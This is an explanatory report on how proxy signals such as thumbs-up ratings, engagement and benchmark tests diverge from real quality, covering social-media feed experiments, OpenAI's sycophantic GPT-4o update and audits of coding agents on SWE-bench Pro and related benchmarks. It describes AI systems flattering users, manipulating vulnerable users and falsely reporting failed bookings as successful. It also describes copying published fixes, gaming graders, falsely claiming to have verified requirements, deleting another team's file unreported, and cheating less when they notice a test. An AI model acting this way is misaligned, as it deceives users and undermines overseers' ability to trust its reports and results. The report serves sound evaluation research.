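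The effect on polarisation calls for some caution because it was one of ten main outcomes and was statistically significant at the usual 5% level but not at the stricter 1% level. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one of the ten being significant at 5%. The result is more believable because the estimated effects of all five rankings were in the same direction and a ten-day experiment on X had found a similar effect of 2.1 points. That experiment, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), used a language model to identify posts in eight categories of partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes and moved them down the feed.

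Stray and colleagues also found that people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms under the rankings tested. Most of the decline came from two rankings. One of these added news and was also among the best at reducing polarisation. The ranking that moved insults down reduced polarisation about as much without significantly worsening people's experience. A platform that wants to close the definition gap therefore has to decide whether to give users what they enjoy or to reduce political hostility, because the same posts will not always do both.

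The experiment could not show how authors would respond if a platform adopted one of these rankings for everyone. Stray and colleagues expect that journalists and politicians would write more constructively. Some probably would, but others might learn which phrases the classifier wrongly labels as compassionate. Unlike a comment counter, the classifier makes errors, and authors with large audiences would have a strong reason to find them.

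### The thumbs-up in ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to rate whether each reply is, for example, correct, helpful and safe. The relative weights of these signals determine how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

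OpenAI gave no weights, but an invented example shows how two changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores the flattering reply 0.3 higher. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, the honest reply still scores higher overall, because 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 is more than 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Now suppose another change lets the model remember the user, which makes its flattery more personal and raises the flattering reply's lead on the thumbs signal to 0.5. The flattering reply then scores higher overall, because 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 is more than 0.14. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

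OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good before the release, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the update.

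The trial was a weak check because it used some of the same evidence as the training. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies users prefer, and how much they use the product. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should get better ratings whether or not it has become more helpful. The expert testers' judgments were closer to a held-out check, since the model had not been trained to please them.

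By Sunday 27 April it was clear to OpenAI that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It then announced changes to its release process:

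- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, can now block a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the user trials look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the approval process.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.

These changes do more to detect sycophancy than to remove its cause. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply at that moment, and people sometimes like agreement more than good advice. This definition gap existed before the update, and policy influence made it worse because training shifted the model towards the replies where approval and good advice differ most.

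### Models that learned which users to manipulate

Five months before the ChatGPT update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from users simulated by other language models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes the experiment, which started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. In each round, the model held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the researchers trained it to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst.

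Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the model began to encourage drug use or violence when users said they wanted this. When a booking tool failed, the model told users the booking had succeeded, since they could not see the error. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers also tested a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users would. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and to behave harmfully only with them. An invented example shows why this wins the most approval. Suppose that 80% of ordinary users approve of sound advice and 10% approve of harmful encouragement, while among the vulnerable 2% of users, 30% approve of sound advice and 90% approve of harmful encouragement.

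| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone's harmful wishes | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable 2% | 80.2% |

A company that ran a user trial of the third model would see a small improvement. If it read 100 randomly chosen conversations, it would have a 13% chance of finding none with a vulnerable user.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no better at detecting the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Williams and colleagues also mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

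The other remedy was to have a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task it stopped the lies and led the model to a subtler trick. It began to talk users out of booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. As with the judges of robot attempts, training moved the model towards behaviour that the second model missed.

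The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them easy to influence. In one of the four settings, which the researchers describe as unrealistic, users who took harmful advice then had a good experience. The later ChatGPT update supports part of their argument with real users, because a reward based on thumbs ratings again appears to have increased sycophancy and the usual tests again missed it. The update doesn't show that ChatGPT treated vulnerable users differently. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare ChatGPT's replies to people who ask for the same advice but differ in how dependent or easily persuaded they seem.

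### Whether preferences themselves changed

A feed or a chatbot might also change what people want, which would be a stronger kind of policy influence. More clicks on angry posts are not enough to show this, since people may only be seeing more of those posts. Williams and colleagues' simulated users cannot show whether this happens either, because fixed instructions determined the users' tastes.

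A Facebook employee's presentation from May 2018 suggests one way the company might have changed its users' habits. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, quote its argument that ranking leaves almost no downside to adding a "friend", because the software hides posts from friends who turn out to be uninteresting, so becoming friends no longer means that two people care about each other. If that is right, a closeness multiplier based on friendship would become less accurate over time. Other employees disagreed, and the argument is more about what people do than what they want.

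The closest evidence comes from a 2023 experiment on X. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that users were randomly assigned to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. The experiment had nearly 5,000 participants and lasted seven weeks, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). People who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Those who switched away from it showed no comparable change in the other direction.

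As Gauthier and colleagues explain, the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following those accounts after it was turned off. But people may keep following an account because they never get round to unfollowing it, and its posts could continue to affect their opinions without any change in what they want to read. The experiment found no effect on which party people identified with.

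A more direct test would begin by asking people to rate a fixed set of posts from unfamiliar accounts. Researchers would then assign participants at random to different feed rankings for several months, return everyone to the same feed with the same followed accounts, and wait a few weeks before asking them to rate the old posts and some new ones. If the groups' ratings still differed, their preferences would probably have changed. For ChatGPT, researchers could similarly give people either a more agreeable or a less agreeable model for some months, then ask them to choose between unlabelled replies from a third model. If preferences had changed, those who had used the more agreeable model would choose flattering replies more often.

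## Tasks marked as solved on SWE-bench Pro

Benchmarks for coding agents use software tests to decide whether a program works, whereas thumbs-up ratings depend on what people like. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code. In SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, the agent receives a description of a real bug and a copy of the project's code from before the developers fixed the bug. It then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code.

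Two sets of tests grade the patch, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the patch fixes the bug. The other passes on the old code and is run again to check that the patch has not broken anything else. The agent should not see either set. The score is the share of tasks for which every test passes.

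The AI data company Scale AI created SWE-bench Pro as a harder version of SWE-bench with longer tasks. Its public part has 731 tasks. The best models' scores on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

The test suite determines which tasks count as solved, and it checks only the finished code. Many of the bugs come from public projects whose developers have already fixed them, so an agent may be able to find the fix and copy it. People use the benchmark to predict how well an agent will fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet, so the true count is the number of tasks the agent solved itself. A copied fix is therefore a false positive even if the code is perfect, though it might satisfy a company that just wants a working program.

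### How Scale AI audited passing runs

In September 2026, Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI audited 3,810 runs that had passed the benchmarks' tests (*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*). The runs came from SWE-bench Pro and four benchmarks for other work, such as using a command line and writing software tests. The team divided them into 29 groups, each containing one model's runs on one benchmark.

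They gave each pass one of three labels:

- A legitimate pass reflects the ability that the task is supposed to test. This is the default.
- An unearned pass does not reflect that ability, but there is too little evidence that the agent deliberately exploited the benchmark.
- A violation is an unearned pass with evidence of a specific way around the task, of the agent's knowing choice to use it, and of its relevance to the grade.

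In one violation, a user's message gave the first six characters of the correct answer, and the agent made up a constant that happened to produce an output beginning with those characters. In another case, the pass was unearned but there was no violation. An agent opened a web page, received only the introduction, and then claimed that the article confirmed an artwork's place on a list. The agent probably made up the claim, but there was no evidence that it did so to exploit a weakness in the grading or that the claim caused the pass.

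Unearned passes without evidence of intent are mostly detector error, because the grader accepts inadequate work even when the agent is not trying to fool it. Violations are policy influence, because the agent's own actions bring in the answer or exploit the grader. This division is imperfect, because an agent that reveals little about its reasons is less likely to receive the violation label. A policy can also learn to exploit a detector without intent, as the simulated robot did when it held its gripper in front of the camera.

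The audit assigned the labels in four steps:

1. Software scanned each run for warning signs, such as access to the project's history, outside websites or grading files.
2. A language model read the run, the scan results, the test output and the submitted work, and chose a label.
3. A second model challenged that label. If the first judge had found the pass legitimate, the second looked for a violation without seeing the first verdict. If the first judge had found it unearned, the second saw the verdict and the reasons for it, and tested whether the evidence supported them.
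4. If the two disagreed, a further model decided. Disagreements changed 7.9% of the verdicts.

Two of the paper's authors then labelled 39 runs independently. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate for 34 runs (87%) and on the exact label for 31 (79%). The automated judges' labels matched theirs on all 31. The authors gave different labels to the other eight, which were presumably the hardest, so those runs cannot be used to check the judges.

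The agreement figures also reveal which runs the authors checked. Luo and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa for the two authors' agreement was 0.25 on whether a pass was legitimate or unearned, and 0.54 on the three labels. Whenever they disagreed, the same author was harsher. All these figures fit only if one author found one legitimate pass among the 39 and the other found six. Across the whole audit, the judges found about 91% of passed tasks legitimate, so a random sample of 39 would have contained about 35 legitimate passes.

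The sample must therefore have been mostly runs the judges had flagged. The check is good evidence that the judges' accusations are usually right, but it provides little evidence about how many violations they missed. Checking a random sample of the passing runs they cleared would provide that evidence. Purpose-built benchmarks such as SpecBench and EvilGenie make cheating easier to identify, but they cannot show how much it contributed to scores on SWE-bench Pro.

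### From Opus 4.7 to GPT-6 Astra

The first three models in the table of SWE-bench Pro results are Anthropic's, and the others are OpenAI's. Legitimate passes are total passes minus the other two kinds. The violation rates in the last column cover only tasks that the same company's earlier models in the table had also passed.

| Model | Tasks tried | Passed | Violations | Other unearned passes | Legitimate passes | Violation rate on matched tasks |
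|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 70 | 66 | 22 | 0 | 44 | 24% of 49 |
| Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 0 | 13 | 73% of 49 |
| Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 32 | 11% of 36 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 2 | 29 | 73 | 2% of 104 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 | 2 | 31 | 68% of 104 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 92 | 0% of 96 |

Legitimate passes rose from 13 for Fable 5 to 32 for Fable 5.1, even though total passes fell from 52 to 36. Judged by the tests alone, Fable 5.1 would look worse. The 13 may understate Fable 5's ability, since it might have solved some of the other tasks itself if it had not found the answers.

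The main cause of the gap also differed between models. GPT-5.1 Codex had 29 unearned passes without a violation and two violations, so most of its gap was detector error. On the same tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had two unearned passes without a violation and 71 violations, so almost all of its gap was policy influence.

Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and the other models had one. A task counts as having a violation if any passing attempt contains one, so the extra attempts probably raised Opus 4.7's rate. The real increase from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 may therefore have been larger than the table shows.

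The fall from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 needs a different check because the number of matched tasks shrank from 49 to 36. If a model stops copying the answer to a task and cannot solve it honestly, it fails, and the task drops out of the comparison. Fable 5 had committed a violation on 12 of the 13 tasks that dropped out.

Luo and colleagues therefore recalculated Fable 5's rate on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 had also passed and got 66.7%, compared with 11.1% for Fable 5.1. The shrinking set of tasks explains only about 7 points of the 62-point drop. It matters even less for OpenAI's models, because GPT-6 Astra passed only eight fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol but had 71 fewer violations.

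A harder problem is that the models did not all have the same opportunities to cheat. Luo and colleagues used existing runs and did not standardise access to the internet or to the projects' histories. The software connecting models to the tasks also differed between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's. Even a model with a strong tendency to copy answers could not do so in a run where it had no access to them.

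Most of the recent fall came from the audit's category for unauthorised use of reference solutions and similar material. Across the five benchmarks, these cases fell from 33 with Fable 5 to 7 with Fable 5.1, and from 84 with GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 with GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues do not attribute this to better alignment, because the newer models may have had less access to the answers, in which case the fall would be due partly to distribution shift. Running the old and new models in identical environments, with the answers equally easy to reach, would separate the two explanations.

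SWE-bench Pro offered unusually good opportunities for violations. It accounts for 138 of the 196 tasks where the audit found them. On the other four benchmarks, no model's violation rate on matched tasks exceeded 13%.

### Scores after sealing the environment

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, a company that sells coding agents, examined 731 runs of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. An automated auditor was given the task and a record of everything the agent did, but not whether the run had passed. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's history. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of successful runs.

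Some agents began looking for an existing solution after realizing there must be one. One agent tried to reproduce a bug using the copy of the program installed in its environment. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug, and it started searching for the fix.

Cursor then removed the old project histories and blocked internet access, except to sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro in the study. Cursor competes with other companies that sell coding agents, and it recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But the study is more credible because Cursor published Composer's result.

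If 63% of Opus 4.8's successful runs retrieved the fix, those runs contributed about 55 points to its score of 87.1%. Sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14 points, so Opus 4.8 could apparently solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. A sealed rerun is therefore a better guide to how much the shortcut raised the score than an audit of violations, which shows how often an agent took the shortcut.

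The sealed score is not perfect either. Blocking the internet can keep an agent from reading documentation that a programmer would normally use, which would lower its score for an unrelated reason. Sealing the environment also does not remove the advantage a model has if it remembers a fix from its training data.

In *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, Zheng, Shang and colleagues (2026) sealed SWE-bench Pro more thoroughly, also hiding leftover answer files and removing identifying information about each task. They tested seven models, according to a summary on a blog about OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The table shows results for two of them alongside Cursor's.

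| Model | Study | Original environment | Sealed environment | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | Jain | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | Jain | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Zheng and colleagues | 78.8% | 57.3% | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Zheng and colleagues | 50.0% | 49.1% | 0.9 |

GLM-5.2 led DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 29 points in the original environment and by eight in the sealed one. Sealing the environment hardly changed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score, so blocking internet access does not necessarily lower scores by much. The blog also reports that GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, had found the model learning to read protected files during training to earn more reward. This supports the view that GLM-5.2's gap was policy influence.

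The seal can also change rankings. Cursor published results for 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark. Composer 2.5 fell from ninth place to last, while the older Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost only 0.3 points and rose from fifteenth to eighth. The size of the drop also seemed to depend on effort, since Opus 4.8 lost 8 to 9 points at its two highest settings and 4 to 5 at the three lower ones.

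Jain concludes that newer models hack far more than older ones, but notes that OpenAI's GPT models did not show the same increase in Cursor's runs. In Scale's audit, GPT-5.6 Sol had one of the highest violation rates. Cursor's list includes GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 but not GPT-5.6 Sol, so both findings may be right. Cursor's agents also tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

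### Correct patches that fail the tests

Tests can also reject a patch that fixes the bug, which makes agents look worse than they are. These false negatives were one of two reasons OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

SWE-bench Verified was itself an attempt to remove bad tasks from the original benchmark. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each one, and kept 500. OpenAI later re-examined 138 of these that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team verified any problem they found. OpenAI reported serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

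- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of the original fix that a correct solution did not need. One test file required a function with a particular name, although the task never mentioned that name.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One set covered three bugs in a mathematical function, but the agent received a description of only one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

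The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. An agent that solved everything else but never guessed the hidden requirements would score 83.6%. The record at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for better programming to raise the score.

Some models could pass faulty tasks because they had memorized the original solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the later software version that introduced it. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks.

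This was OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark, and it made the faulty tests more damaging. The original fix always passes, even when the tests are much too strict, so an agent that remembers or copies it passes, while one that works out its own correct solution can fail. The faults therefore increase the reward for finding the original fix.

Scale's audit could easily miss cases where a model remembered the fix. Its judges look for evidence in the record of the agent's actions, and a model that recalls the answer does not have to open a file or visit a website to find it. This may have contributed to the newest models' low violation rates, although the audit provides no evidence that it did.

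OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Investigator agents examined these, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

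Some of these faults make tasks too easy. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the fault the engineers cited most often was tests that checked too little, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%. In one example from Scale's audit, a task required a setting to default to "1.0", but existing tests passed only if it was empty. The agent removed the default to satisfy these tests, and its solution passed. In its summary, the agent admitted removing the default but still claimed to have verified every requirement.

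Roughly 23% to 25% of SWE-bench Pro tasks have faults that could make an honest agent fail, not counting tasks whose tests check too little. An agent that solved every other task but never guessed a hidden requirement would score about 75% to 77%. Opus 4.8 scored above this range in Cursor's original environment (87.1%) and below it in the sealed one (73.0%). Agents sometimes guess what a test requires, so this limit is approximate, but a score far above it is a reason to look for copied or remembered answers.

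Zheng and colleagues found fewer faults than OpenAI did. They corrected 102 tasks (14%), 75 of which had tests that were too narrow. They started from 119 reports of problems, whereas OpenAI screened the entire benchmark, which probably explains much of the difference. The corrections raised GLM-5.2's score in the sealed environment from 57.3% to 59.5%. The model had lost 21.5 points when the researchers sealed the environment, so for this model, false positives distorted the original score much more than the false negatives they corrected.

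### Closing every route to the answer

Scale's researchers also tried to repair three tasks, two from SWE-bench Pro and one from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of specialised professional work. They checked separately whether a repair blocked the route an agent had used and whether it blocked access to the information itself. To test the first, they replayed the recorded exploit in the repaired environment. To test the second, they let agents attempt the task afresh and had the same judges examine any passes.

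In the first SWE-bench Pro task, an agent had copied the developers' fix from the project's history. A person and an automated system each repaired the task by removing the fix from the environment. The recorded exploit then failed, and new attempts produced legitimate passes. The task's settings also referred to the fix in a field that the benchmark's software never used, so editing only that field would have had no effect.

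The task from Agents' Last Exam required a digital description of an industrial robot. Three models had found an existing description online, each in a different place. Blocking those addresses would have left any other copies available, so the researchers blocked all external network access. Each model then had three new attempts. Only one of the nine succeeded, when Fable 5 worked out the robot's joint positions from the supplied 3D shapes. This success showed that the task was still possible, though much harder, without network access.

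The other SWE-bench Pro task shows why replaying an exploit is not enough to verify a repair. The first repair blocked access to the project's history, and the replay failed. But the environment still contained a readable copy of a hidden test, and one of seven new attempts found it. The researchers deleted the copy and had two models make up to four more attempts each. No attempt reached the protected information, and one passed legitimately.

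That final round was a weak test by itself. If the leak had remained and each attempt still had a one-in-seven chance of finding it, all eight attempts would have missed it 29% of the time. Deleting a known copy is better evidence that this leak is gone, but there could be another copy that agents rarely find. Luo and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the agents and number of attempts they tested, and recommend further audits as models change.

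### Cheating rates in December 2026

The AI security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison in early December 2026. Its reward-hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks, rather than SWE-bench Pro problems, and measures how often they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with figures from the same test reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

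| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

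Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 cheated less than Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models faced the same scenarios, so differences in access are a less likely explanation here than in Scale's audit. This makes it more plausible that the recent fall in cheating on SWE-bench Pro also reflects a change in the models.

Small differences in the table mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it is unclear whether that model cheats less than Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

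The UK's AI Security Institute had tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks that summer. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. According to CyberScoop, the institute found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and its researchers suspect training methods are responsible. That would explain how violations could rise from one model to the next and then fall sharply in an even newer one.

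A low rate of cheating may also mean that a model recognises the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task designed to tempt agents into cheating. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

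The author calls these results tentative, and they come from a single task. They do not show that Fable 5.2 recognised Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, since those may look more like ordinary work. Gray Swan could check this by running each scenario with and without such a line. If the line made little difference, either the model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, or it had already recognised the test. Comparing the results with a sample of the model's routine work would help distinguish the two.

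## Test suites and graders used to train coding agents

A benchmark such as SWE-bench Pro uses tests to compare finished agents. Developers also train agents by reinforcement learning, using a grader (a test suite, a language-model judge or both) that rewards passing attempts. A false positive, where a wrong solution passes, makes a benchmark score too high, and in training it also teaches the agent to repeat whatever produced the pass.

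### How a rare false positive becomes common

Suppose an agent passes 30% of the time when it works honestly. In 1% of its attempts it uses a shortcut instead, which fools the grader 90% of the time. In a simplified form of training, the developers keep the passing attempts and train the agent to imitate them. The next round then has the same mix of shortcuts and honest work as the passes did:

new ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts = old ratio × (e / h)

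Here e is the pass rate of the shortcut and h is the pass rate of honest work. With e = 0.9 and h = 0.3, the ratio triples each round.

| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the shortcut | Measured pass rate | True pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 30.6% | 29.7% |
| 2 | 8% | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| 4 | 45% | 57.0% | 16.5% |
| 6 | 88% | 82.8% | 3.6% |

The measured rate rises throughout, while the true rate falls almost to zero. At the start, only about 3% of the passes are false, so a developer who checked 50 would have a 22% chance of finding no false ones. The example assumes that the agent's honest work does not improve. Improvement would slow the spread of the shortcut, or stop it if h rose above e.

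The ratio e/h is largest on hard tasks, where honest attempts rarely pass. False negatives also increase it. If the grader rejected half of the correct honest solutions, h would fall to 0.15 and the ratio would grow sixfold each round.

### Two cases from training

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, trained two copies of the same model with different graders. The tasks were logic puzzles, not programming. In each puzzle, the model was given descriptions of trains and had to find a rule that explains why some go east and others west, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The weaker grader checked only whether the answer gave the right direction for each train in the puzzle, so a model could pass by listing the names of the eastbound trains. The stricter grader gave the trains new names and checked the answer again, so that a list of the old names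 would fail but a real rule would still work.

When the model was trained with the weaker grader, a gap between the two graders' scores appeared partway through training and kept widening, while with the stricter grader the gap stayed near zero. The two runs differed only in the grader, so this is good evidence that the weaker grader caused the model to learn the shortcut. It is less convincing evidence that the model trained with the stricter grader learned no shortcuts, because any shortcut that survived the renaming would have passed both graders and left no gap.

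Helff and colleagues also tested existing models on puzzles at 20 difficulty levels. They found 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones, which fits the idea that shortcuts help most where honest attempts often fail.

In the other case, the agent acts as a personal assistant. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tasks from Meta that take place on a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps. The grader compares every change the agent makes with a list of the changes the task requires. It uses rules to check exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, and a language-model judge to check whether the wording of a message is equivalent to the reference.

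In search tasks, the agent only has to find a fact and send it to the user, so its grade depends almost entirely on the judge. When Froger and colleagues trained an agent with an early version of the grader, the agent learned to fill its answers with text that looked like increasingly complex computer code. The answers contained no useful information, but the code-like text led the judge to accept them. The researchers then added a task-independent check on the style of the message. They report, without figures, that this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments.

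They did measure the accuracy of the grader on 450 runs that people had labelled:

| Grader | Agreement with people | Share of accepted runs that were real successes | Share of real successes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Rules combined with the judge | 98% | 99% | 95% |

These figures imply that about 140 of the 450 runs were real successes. The judge alone accepted about a third of the failures, and the combined grader accepted fewer than 1%. But the runs came from various models that had not trained against this grader. Such models would have little reason to write meaningless code to a user, so the test could easily have missed the weakness that training revealed.

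### Tests that the agent cannot see

Developers can use held-out tests to check whether a coding agent is learning to pass the visible tests without doing the task. This may be happening if the agent's score rises on the visible tests but not on the held-out ones.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to 30 large programming tasks, from a program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might include one test for joining two tables and another for grouping the results, while a hidden test uses both in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests. The agents were not being trained, but they repeatedly revised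 their code to pass the visible tests, which puts similar pressure on a test suite.

Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

Almost every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores rose by about 27 percentage points (28 in the paper's summary) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, meaning that a program passed all the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a rough guide to the risk for any particular program.

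More work on the code did not reliably close the gap. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a gap of 43 to 48 points with each of three methods for choosing which draft to improve next.

A gap does not prove that an agent cheated. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, which is clearly reward hacking. Another might build each feature honestly but fail to make the features work together. Zhao and colleagues include this second failure in their measure, and it could explain why weaker models had larger gaps. The distinction hardly matters to a developer who needs a working database, because the program is faulty either way. It matters more in training, where more practice could fix a lack of skill but the remedy for an exploit is a better grader.

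In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems, with the test files in a folder the agents could read and edit. They hid 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten, and also had language models judge the finished solutions. People reviewed the suspicious cases. The language models were very effective at detecting gamed tests when the problem was unambiguous, and the hidden tests added little.

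The published percentages show how often the hidden tests failed to distinguish shortcuts from honest solutions. The three agents made 435 attempts in total on the 145 unambiguous problems. Nine solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Five of these were shortcuts, and four were honest solutions that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Another four shortcuts passed all the tests, so the hidden tests caught only five of the nine shortcuts that had passed the visible tests.

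Hidden tests and a judge can disagree about a program because the tests check its output while the judge reads its code. Suppose a program takes a shortcut that gives the right answer in 90% of cases. It has about a 35% chance of passing ten randomly chosen hidden tests, but a judge might see at once that it returns zero for every large input. A program that takes no shortcut but fails in 1% of cases has about a 10% chance of failing at least one of the ten tests, although a judge would find nothing suspicious in it.

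The choice of hidden tests also helps explain why they revealed more in SpecBench. Gabor and colleagues drew their hidden tests at random from the same set as the visible ones, so a shortcut that passed the visible tests often passed the hidden ones too. SpecBench's hidden tests differ in kind from its visible ones, and memorised answers to single features are little help in passing them.

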